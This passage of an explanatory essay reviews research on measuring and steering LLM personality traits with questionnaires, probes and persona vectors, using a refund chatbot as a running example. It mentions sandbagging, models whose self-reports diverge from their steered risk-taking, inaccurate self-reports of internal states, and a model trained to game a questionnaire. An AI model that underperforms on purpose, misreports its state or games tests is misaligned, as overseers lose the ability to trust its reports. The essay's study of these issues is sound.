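Here $s$ is the trait score, $a$ is the average activation and the weights $w$ are the direction. A scale with ten items rated from 1 to 5 has only 41 possible totals, so each regression has very few points to fit. Because each activation consists of thousands of numbers, the regression can fit almost any set of scores perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures the trait, and the directions have to work on new material.

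When the prompt told the model to respond in line with an adjective, the directions separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, most clearly in the middle and late layers. So the directions also work as probes on text worded differently from the questionnaire. But the scores came from how the model represents each character, and the descriptions explained those same scores. The probes may therefore detect extraversion as Llama represents it. Human ratings of the characters could have checked this.

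The directions for the five traits were nearly at right angles to one another. This doesn't contradict the overlapping directions that Hsu, Geng and their colleagues found, because the angle between two directions depends on the method as well as the model. Regression finds the direction that best predicts one score, whereas a difference between averages includes everything that changes along with that score.

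### Where steering works and where it fades

Frising and Balcells steered the model in every layer at the end of the prompt, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that set the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more extraverted and a negative one more introverted. When $\alpha$ went beyond about 0.4 in either direction, the output became gibberish.

Their forced-choice test had five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, such as "I have little to say". The model had to select the five of these ten that described it best. With the most effective direction, its choices moved in steps from one extreme to the other as $\alpha$ increased. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire the researchers had used to find the direction. They ran this test only for extraversion.

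When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements whatever the value of $\alpha$. Steering also had no obvious effect on extraversion in open text. When asked to describe a difficult decision, the model told different stories at different values of $\alpha$, about an upset friend, a job in another city or a career in music, but none seemed clearly more extraverted than the others. Frising and Balcells read these replies but did not score them, so they could have missed a subtle effect. They also suggest that the situation in a prompt may override the steering.

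One of their examples closely resembles the shop's situation. With descriptions of Tony Soprano in its prompt, a smaller Llama model answered a question about primary colours irritably, but it replied to a dissatisfied customer in ordinary customer-service language, apologising and offering to put things right. A direction that changes questionnaire answers may influence a refund conversation even less than a full description of Tony Soprano does.

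### Steering the answers without the behaviour

Frising and Balcells didn't measure behaviour numerically, so their study can't show how much questionnaire answers and behaviour differ. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured both while adding the same direction. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. The models answered two questionnaires and did two tasks, a card game and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst the balloon.

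An effect counted only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random directions. The researchers compared several ways of finding the risk direction, and each fraction in the table is the share of combinations of method, model and measure in which it had such an effect:

| Source of the direction | Effect on questionnaire answers | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
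| The model's own choices in a task | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Directions from trait descriptions, which are closest to those of Frising and Balcells, changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played. Only the instructions seemed to affect both. Much of the instructions' effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as a phrase about flipping as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

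The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed the answers. By combining one of each, Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report more caution while it took more risks, or the reverse. These attempts succeeded in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This should have been much harder if a single risk-taking trait controlled both answers and behaviour.

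The directions that did change behaviour were also narrow. A direction derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. It may represent something like "turn over more cards" instead of a general willingness to take risks. The study covers one trait in fairly small models, so it can't rule out a shared cause for other traits or in larger models. But it shows that an intervention can change test answers without changing the behaviour the test is supposed to explain.

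### Representing a trait and having one

A psychologist who has studied narcissism for decades can predict how a narcissist will answer a questionnaire. If a brain scan could read that knowledge, it would show a detailed representation of narcissism, including its links to envy and entitlement, but this would not show that the psychologist is a narcissist.

Most of the evidence from Hsu, Geng, Frising and their colleagues is of this kind. Their prompts describe a student or a fictional character, and the activations contain information about that person. A model needs such information to predict what people will say next. The activations can therefore represent a customer's anger or a gangster's temper without either being a trait of the chatbot.

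For a model to have a trait, its representation of that trait would also have to influence what it does when the prompt doesn't describe anyone, and do so in much the same way across many conversations. If a chatbot is agreeable, weakening the direction that represents agreeableness should reduce the unjustified refunds it gives as well as its questionnaire scores. The strong reading of test scores requires evidence like this.

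A psychologist has a personality apart from the people he or she studies, but a chatbot's assistant may itself be a character that the network represents. If the network represents the assistant as agreeable, and that representation makes the assistant give in to customers, then representing the trait is nearly the same as having it. Engineers would still have to show that the representation is of the assistant and that it affects the assistant's decisions.

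In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether models' self-ratings reflect their internal states. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each turn of a conversation, the model rated its own state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. These are momentary states rather than lasting traits, but the same question applies to personality questionnaires.

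The model's ratings of itself were only slightly more strongly associated with its third-person ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44) than with its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38), so they may mostly reflect the mood of the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi also cite research in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in the text, so the probe readings may not be specific to the assistant either.

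Asking the models for a rating typically moved the probe scores by 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved them just as much. Where a rating was reliably related to its probe, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance before the question and 13.6% after it. Steering along the probes changed most of the ratings in the expected direction, so the models used some of this information when answering. But the ratings were a poor measure of the models' state before the question.

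According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a self-report reflects an internal state only if it is accurate, depends causally on that state, and does so without the influence running through text the model has already written. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its developer trained it to. A chatbot could correctly describe itself as agreeable for the same reason.

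### What tests and probes can offer each other

Psychological tests can give probe researchers better labels. Many probes rely on a contrast between text with and without a trait, but questionnaire scores are graded, so researchers can check whether a probe distinguishes someone slightly anxious from someone very anxious. People's answers also provide a reference that doesn't come from the model. Researchers can't compare a single direction, such as one for loneliness, with human correlations between traits, but with directions for 16 traits they can check whether the relationships between them match the 120 pairwise correlations found in people.

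Test theory also suggests checks that researchers often don't run on probes. One is reliability, which means that two halves of the data should give roughly the same direction. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, only nine of the 16 directions that Hsu and colleagues extracted reached a reliability of 0.3, far below the usual minimum for a questionnaire. Discriminant evidence, which shows whether a self-rating is more closely related to the probe for its own construct than to other probes, is just as useful. Martorell and Bianchi compared each self-rating with all four of their probes, and the probe for the same construct was the closest match in only nine of 32 cases, compared with the eight expected by chance. Correlating happiness ratings with a happiness probe alone would not have revealed this.

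Probes don't require the model to describe itself, so agreement between a questionnaire and a probe is stronger convergent evidence than agreement between two questionnaires. But researchers need to read the activations before the model sees the questionnaire, because otherwise the probe may pick up the rating itself.

Probes may also detect something that a self-report misses. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added an artificial "pain" state to a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could read it where the answer formed. The researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. Yet when they asked about it in several ways, the model didn't report it more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A low score on a distress questionnaire would have been misleading in this case.

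For the refund chatbot, the engineers could use graded character descriptions to train a probe for agreeableness, then read it in ordinary refund conversations just before each decision. They would have to keep the customer's message the same, or the probe might pick up the customer's friendliness instead of the chatbot's agreeableness. If the readings predicted which requests the chatbot approved, and removing the probe's direction from the model reduced unjustified approvals without affecting justified ones, agreeableness would be a plausible part of the mechanism. If removing it changed only the questionnaire score, the engineers would need another explanation for the refunds.

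## Changing a model with the help of test scores

Suppose the shop's engineers decide to keep their refund chatbot and correct it. It approves 10% of unjustified requests, and they think that a test of how easily it gives in to pressure could help them lower that figure. Premise 5 holds that interventions guided by such a score change behaviour as intended. To act on it, the engineers would go through five steps:

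1. Choose a target. They want to halve unjustified approvals without refusing more justified requests, and they expect this to require a lower score for giving in.
2. Measure the chatbot's score and its refund decisions.
3. Intervene, for example by rewriting its instructions.
4. Give the test again under the same conditions.
5. Count refund decisions again, and look for side effects that the test doesn't cover, such as rudeness.

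If the score falls but refunds don't, they picked the wrong score and have to return to step 1. If refunds fall but the score doesn't, the intervention works without the test. Reuben's and Serapio-García's teams both moved scores in the intended direction, but most of their evidence goes no further than step 4.

The change in the score also has to be larger than its random error. Suppose the score varies across wordings of the test with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The difference between two scores, each from one random wording, then has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2}$, or 0.28, so even a fall of half a point could come from the wording. Averaging ten wordings before the intervention and ten after it reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.09.

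### Prompt, activations or training

| Where to intervene | Cost | Durability | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few lines of text | Works only while the text is in the context, and may fade in long conversations | Can name one behaviour exactly, but trait words bring other associations with them |
| Activations | Access to the network, and a few hundred replies to find a direction | Works only while a program adds the direction | The strength is adjustable, but directions overlap and large additions garble the output |
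| Training | Thousands of examples and the computing power to train on them | Stays in the parameters until further training changes them | Can target particular decisions, but effects elsewhere are hard to foresee |

The prompt is the obvious place to start changing a model, and often the only option for a shop that rents its chatbot from a commercial provider. But its effect can fade. Fitz and colleagues cite research in which models followed their instructions less closely as a conversation went on. Training avoids this problem, but mistakes made in training are harder to undo.

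### Personality prompts and benchmark scores

Fitz and colleagues prompted models with the same adjectives as Serapio-García's team and measured the effects on benchmarks as well as on a questionnaire. They wrote prompts for low, medium and high levels of each Big Five trait. To lower conscientiousness, for example, they told a model to respond as someone "extremely messy", "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and seven similar things. On the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the low, medium and high prompts reliably moved scores towards 1, 3 and 5 respectively.

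They then put the same prompts before benchmark questions. The main results cover GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Low conscientiousness had the largest effect. All three models lost 20 to 40 percentage points on safety benchmarks and also did much worse on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. High conscientiousness had a smaller effect. It raised GPT-4.1's score on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points and Llama 3's by 6.9, while Llama 4's fell slightly. High extraversion lowered all three models' scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

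Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality is a powerful way to control a model and is largely separate from capability. The result for low conscientiousness is weak evidence for this, because telling a model to be extremely careless is close to telling it to answer wrongly. A model playing a careless person may give a wrong answer even when it could give the right one, and Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility of such "sandbagging". They could investigate it by checking whether the wrong answers to moral questions tend to be selfish or are random. Lower scores also aren't worse on every safety benchmark. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a model that fails its questions reveals less dangerous knowledge.

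A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism is more informative. It lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral judgements by 26.4 points and Llama 3's by 22.0, while their MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. Careless answering should have lowered scores on both tests. But low conscientiousness alone had reduced MMLU scores substantially, and it is unclear why the combined prompt hardly did.

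The differences between models matter most for premise 5. Prompting for high neuroticism lowered Llama 3's score on everyday moral judgements by 10.5 points but had a much smaller effect on GPT-4.1, although the prompts moved questionnaire scores predictably in all the models. An engineer who had only the questionnaire scores would have expected similar effects. Those scores showed only that a prompt had changed the questionnaire answers, so the engineer would still have needed the benchmarks to find out what else had changed. Fitz and colleagues also used only one wording for each prompt, and they warn that small changes to the wording could produce large swings.

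### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Hsu and colleagues adapted for their study of loneliness and other traits, let researchers change the activations instead. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A language model first writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts and 40 questions likely to bring out the trait. For the trait "evil", *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists pairs with one prompt for malicious replies and one for ethical, helpful replies. For the refund chatbot, the language model might write one prompt instructing the chatbot to give insistent customers whatever they want, and another instructing it to apply the rules however much they insist.

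The model under study answers half of the questions with both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half to check the result. As in Hsu's study, the direction $v$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies.

The projection $s = h \cdot v$ then measures how far some new activations $h$ point in the direction of the trait. Engineers can use the direction in three ways:

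- To monitor drift, they run the same conversations through the chatbot every week and after every update. A rising projection means that its activations increasingly resemble those from the "give in" replies.
- To flag training data, they compute the projection for each reply they plan to train on and compare it with the projection for the chatbot's own reply to the same request. If old transcripts from a generous employee score much higher, someone should read them before training starts.
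- To steer, they add a multiple of the direction, $\alpha v$, to the activations while the chatbot writes.

The projection is a promising monitor, but it may work better for one end of a trait than for the other. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, extracted a direction for altruism from Qwen 2.5 7B. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised the projection, as expected, but prompts that encouraged selfishness gave about the same readings as no prompt at all. Either the model was already selfish by default or the direction doesn't capture selfishness. If the direction doesn't capture it, a monitor could miss a model that was becoming more selfish.

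The direction may also change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions continue to shift throughout pretraining, though mostly early on. Engineers should therefore extract the direction again after extensive retraining. Otherwise they can't tell whether the chatbot's tendency has changed or only how its activations represent it.

There is one job for which the projection is useless, namely checking whether steering worked. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the reading at that layer to

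$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot v = h \cdot v + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

It rises by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$ as a matter of arithmetic, even if the chatbot's next word stays exactly the same.

### Adding and scaling traits

Feng and colleagues extracted ten directions, one for each end of the Big Five traits, and checked whether they could treat them like quantities. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the steered model's replies expressed a trait, from 0 to 100. Some of the averages were:

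| Direction | No steering | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering could make the model thoroughly careless but no more dependable than it already was. Fitz and colleagues found something similar with prompts. The model may have reached its limit, or the rating scale may have, since the judge's score was already 93.5 out of 100 and left little room to show an improvement.

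For their main check, Feng and colleagues used the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Because models' self-reports often differ from their behaviour, they had GPT-4o turn each item into a situation and GPT-4.1-mini rate the model's response from 1 to 5. For most traits, the amount of steering correlated with the resulting score at more than 0.9. Adding the outgoing and compassionate directions raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate direction from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On another benchmark of personality in text, steering scored 9.60 and a model trained for the purpose scored 9.61, so steering can apparently match training with much less computation.

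A high correlation doesn't guarantee a large effect, though. In the 0-to-100 ratings, including those for $\alpha = -1$, the amount of steering correlates at about 0.98 with both the outgoing and the self-interested ratings. Yet the outgoing ratings rose by 74.5 points over that range and the self-interested ones by only 16.

Situations are a better check than self-descriptions, but the model still only writes about what it would do. GPT-4.1-mini scored both the trait ratings and the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues compared this judge with human experts and other models, so a quirk of the judge is a less likely explanation for the results. This comparison can't show whether a compassionate decision would follow a compassionate reply.

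### Forgiving words and cautious payments

Economic games let researchers compare a model's decisions with its words, because each reply contains an amount of money and a justification. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone else. Sun and Zhang's model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they added three times the altruism direction. The model also wrote about being kind when steered towards altruism, and often about "utility" when steered away from it.

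So a direction extracted from contrasting prompts can change decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues had found that directions from trait descriptions changed only questionnaire answers, while directions from task instructions often also changed behaviour. Sun and Zhang's direction may work because it came from replies to dilemmas about giving something up to help others, a choice similar to the one in the dictator game.

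Even so, steering usually changed the model's words more than the amounts it gave. In a game where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but increased the payment by only half. Weak steering away from altruism slightly reduced generosity, but stronger steering in the same direction increased the offers in two games.

As Sun and Zhang steered the model more strongly towards forgiveness, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but its choices in a trust game became less forgiving. In this game, the model decides how much money to send to a partner who has previously betrayed it. The amount triples before it reaches the partner, who then chooses how much to return. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent small sums of around $30. Without steering, it had more often sympathised with the partner's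 difficulties and pointed out what both could gain.

Sending a little money to someone who has cheated you is arguably a sensible kind of forgiveness, but then the rating and the payment measure different things, and someone who wants the model to send more money can't use the rating as a guide. The experiments cover only one small model, and the same kind of AI judge helped select the replies for the direction and rated the results. The gap between words and money is still convincing, because the amounts don't depend on anybody's opinion of the tone.

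### Overlapping directions

An engineer who makes the chatbot less compliant may also make it colder. If $v$ is the direction for compliance and $w$ the direction for warmth, steering along $v$ changes the projection on $w$ to

$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot w = h \cdot w + \alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

When both directions have length 1, $v \cdot w$ is their cosine. If the cosine is 0.4, lowering compliance by 10 units also lowers warmth by 4 units.

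Such overlaps are common. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that its trait directions were "neither orthogonal nor independent", with a notable overlap between agreeableness and openness. Feng and colleagues describe theirs as roughly at right angles, but also found that "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions. Some overlap is natural. In Yang and colleagues' human sample, extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness, so a model that learned from human text would probably connect these traits too.

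Engineers can subtract the shared part, which leaves $v' = v - (v \cdot w)\,w$. Steering along $v'$ no longer changes the projection on warmth. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* applied a similar correction to all five traits at once, and steering became substantially less effective. Part of what makes a chatbot less compliant may be the same thing that makes it less warm.

Even directions at right angles may not have independent effects. The regression directions that Frising and Balcells found hardly overlapped, but a model's later layers process the added directions and can mix their effects again. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which geometrically independent directions still had related effects on behaviour. The paper also examines combined targets, such as a character who is both imaginative and logical.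 A direction extracted for the combination resembled the sum of the two single directions, but the sum did not account for a substantial part of it. Each direction was based on only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, so some of the remainder may reflect peculiarities of those characters.

The engineers should measure the other traits after every intervention instead of relying on the angles. A broad questionnaire is useful for this because it covers traits they didn't intend to change. If its scores are valid for the chatbot, it can show that the chatbot has become more anxious or less open while they were working on its compliance.

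### Changing preferences instead of traits

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) uses a different part of test theory. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to place things on a scale by asking people to compare them two at a time. Mazeika and colleagues applied his statistical model to 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer.

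In Thurstone's model, the value or utility of each outcome varies a little from one comparison to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. How likely a respondent is to choose $x$ over $y$ depends on the difference between the two means, relative to how much the utilities vary:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z)$$

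The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If $x$ has a mean of 1.0, $y$ has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the probability is $\Phi(0.8)$, or 0.79. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the choices. If one scale predicts choices it wasn't fitted to, the preferences are coherent.

Models' preferences became more coherent as the models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

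The choices behind that ratio may have been less extreme than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving $N$ lives as $a \ln N + b$ for each country. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. If $a$ is only 0.2, the number of lives barely changes the utility, and a difference of 0.46 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is enough to give a ratio of ten to one. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the same difference means that the model chooses Japanese over American lives 68% of the time when the numbers are equal.

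Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's preferences by training it. Their target was a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B voted as six different people with profiles from US census data, and the share of votes for option A became the target $p$. They trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to minimise, in essence,

$$-p \log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B) + \sum_l \lVert h^l(x) - h_0^l(x) \rVert^2$$

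If four of the six citizens vote for A, the first two terms push the probability of answering "A" towards 0.67. The last term penalises any difference between the activations $h^l$ and the original activations $h_0^l$ at each layer $l$ when the model processes ordinary requests $x$.

Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 questions that the researchers had kept out of training. The outcomes in those questions had probably still appeared in training, because all the questions paired up the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Political bias also fell, but that measurement used the same kind of forced choice.

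The best evidence on behaviour outside this format comes from open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The free answer matched the model's highest-ranked option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses its preferences. But the answers could also match because training did not change the preferences on those particular questions, and then they would not show that new preferences carry over to free answers. A better test would use only questions on which training had reversed the preference, and check whether the free answers reversed as well. The last term of the training objective protects the model's abilities by penalising changes in how it processes ordinary requests, but this may also keep the new preferences from affecting ordinary conversations.

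### When indifference is an option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries with a four-point scale that had no middle option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that for every pair. They concluded that the way researchers ask largely produces such answers. They also found that reversing the order of the options or asking for numbers instead of words often shifted five models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

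Mazeika and colleagues have a partial defence, because they presented every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked A would come out as indifferent. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when they changed the language, the wording or the labels, so it is more than noise. But people who truthfully say they value all lives equally might still lean one way if forced to choose thousands of times. GPT-4o may also have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer. Its answers alone can't show whether it would follow the lean or the neutrality if it had to allocate real aid.

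Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They fitted rankings for seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges that didn't see the promise compared the texts.

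| Contrast | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urgent request for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' own preferences had at most a small effect. The other rows show that this wasn't because the judges couldn't detect better writing. Preferences may still affect behaviour in other cases. The models may have treated the sponsor as part of a story, and Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a model's conduct by changing how it ranks outcomes.

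Other researchers have begun to observe choices that have consequences within a task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty describe models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) likewise studies choices between real tasks. A single scale may also be inadequate, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several rankings per model. If so, training towards a single ranking would have the wrong target.

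### Learning the answers

All these methods face the same objection when one questionnaire both defines the target and judges success. Suppose the shop's engineers train two copies of the chatbot to be less agreeable. They train Copy 1 on questionnaire items with the desired answers and Copy 2 on conversations in which an employee politely refuses unjustified refunds:

| | Before | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
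|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, items used in training Copy 1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Agreeableness, new items | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Unjustified refunds approved | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Justified refunds approved | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Copy 1 has learned how a disagreeable person answers a questionnaire. An engineer who looked only at the scores would choose it over Copy 2 and see no improvement in refunds. New items don't expose the problem, because Copy 1 can apply this to any statement that looks like part of a personality test. The questionnaire may have predicted refunds before the training, but it no longer does.

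Zai and colleagues steered language models instead of training them, and used the same questionnaire to find the steering directions and to measure their effect. They had the models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and gave each character a questionnaire based on Carl Jung's theory of personality. They then derived the directions from the characters with the highest and lowest scores. Steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's score for "extroverted feeling" from 81.6 out of 100 to as low as 39.7 and as high as 92.4. Zai and colleagues claim only that they can control questionnaire scores. Anyone who wants to use their directions to change how a chatbot treats customers would have to show separately that this works.

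The objection applies to some interventions more than others. Reuben's team trained models on sentences that didn't contain the questionnaire items, so the models couldn't memorise the answers from them. A prompt or persona that makes self-reports more consistent may leave behaviour as variable as before, even though nobody trained the model on the test.

### What a sound check requires

The engineers should write down what counts as success before they intervene. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance because small changes in method can produce almost any conclusion about a model's preferences. They also suggest that critics try to show that the result doesn't hold. In the shop's plan, the engineers would name the share of unjustified refunds as the main outcome and specify how many requests to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 6% at the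 usual 5% significance level, they need about 720 unjustified requests for each version of the chatbot.

The final check has to differ from the training in format as well as wording. If the engineers chose the intervention with a questionnaire, they should judge it by refund decisions in realistic conversations. They should count approvals rather than ask a model whether the replies sound firm, because the forgiveness experiment shows how far a judge's impression can differ from the decision.

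The engineers also need comparisons. If they steer the chatbot, they should also try steering it equally strongly in random directions, because any large disturbance might reduce approvals by confusing it. They should also test an obvious alternative, such as the instruction "Check the purchase date and don't make exceptions." If that instruction reduces unjustified refunds as much as an intervention guided by an agreeableness score, the test has added nothing. When an intervention appears to have no effect, they also need to test one that is known to work, such as Zhou and Ackerman's request for effort, to show that their measurements could have detected a change.

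To find out whether the score can guide them, the engineers should try several kinds of intervention, each at several strengths. The score is useful if unjustified refunds fall more when the score falls more, including under interventions that the engineers didn't use to choose the test. One success isn't enough to show this, because the score and the refunds may have fallen for separate reasons.

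The engineers should measure side effects separately. For example, they can check whether the model still approves justified refunds, answers product questions accurately, and remains polite, and whether the traits they meant to leave alone have changed. They should repeat these checks late in long conversations and after every update. They should also check whether the test score still predicts refunds, because even a successful intervention can break that connection. If the score no longer predicts refunds, they need a different test before they intervene again.
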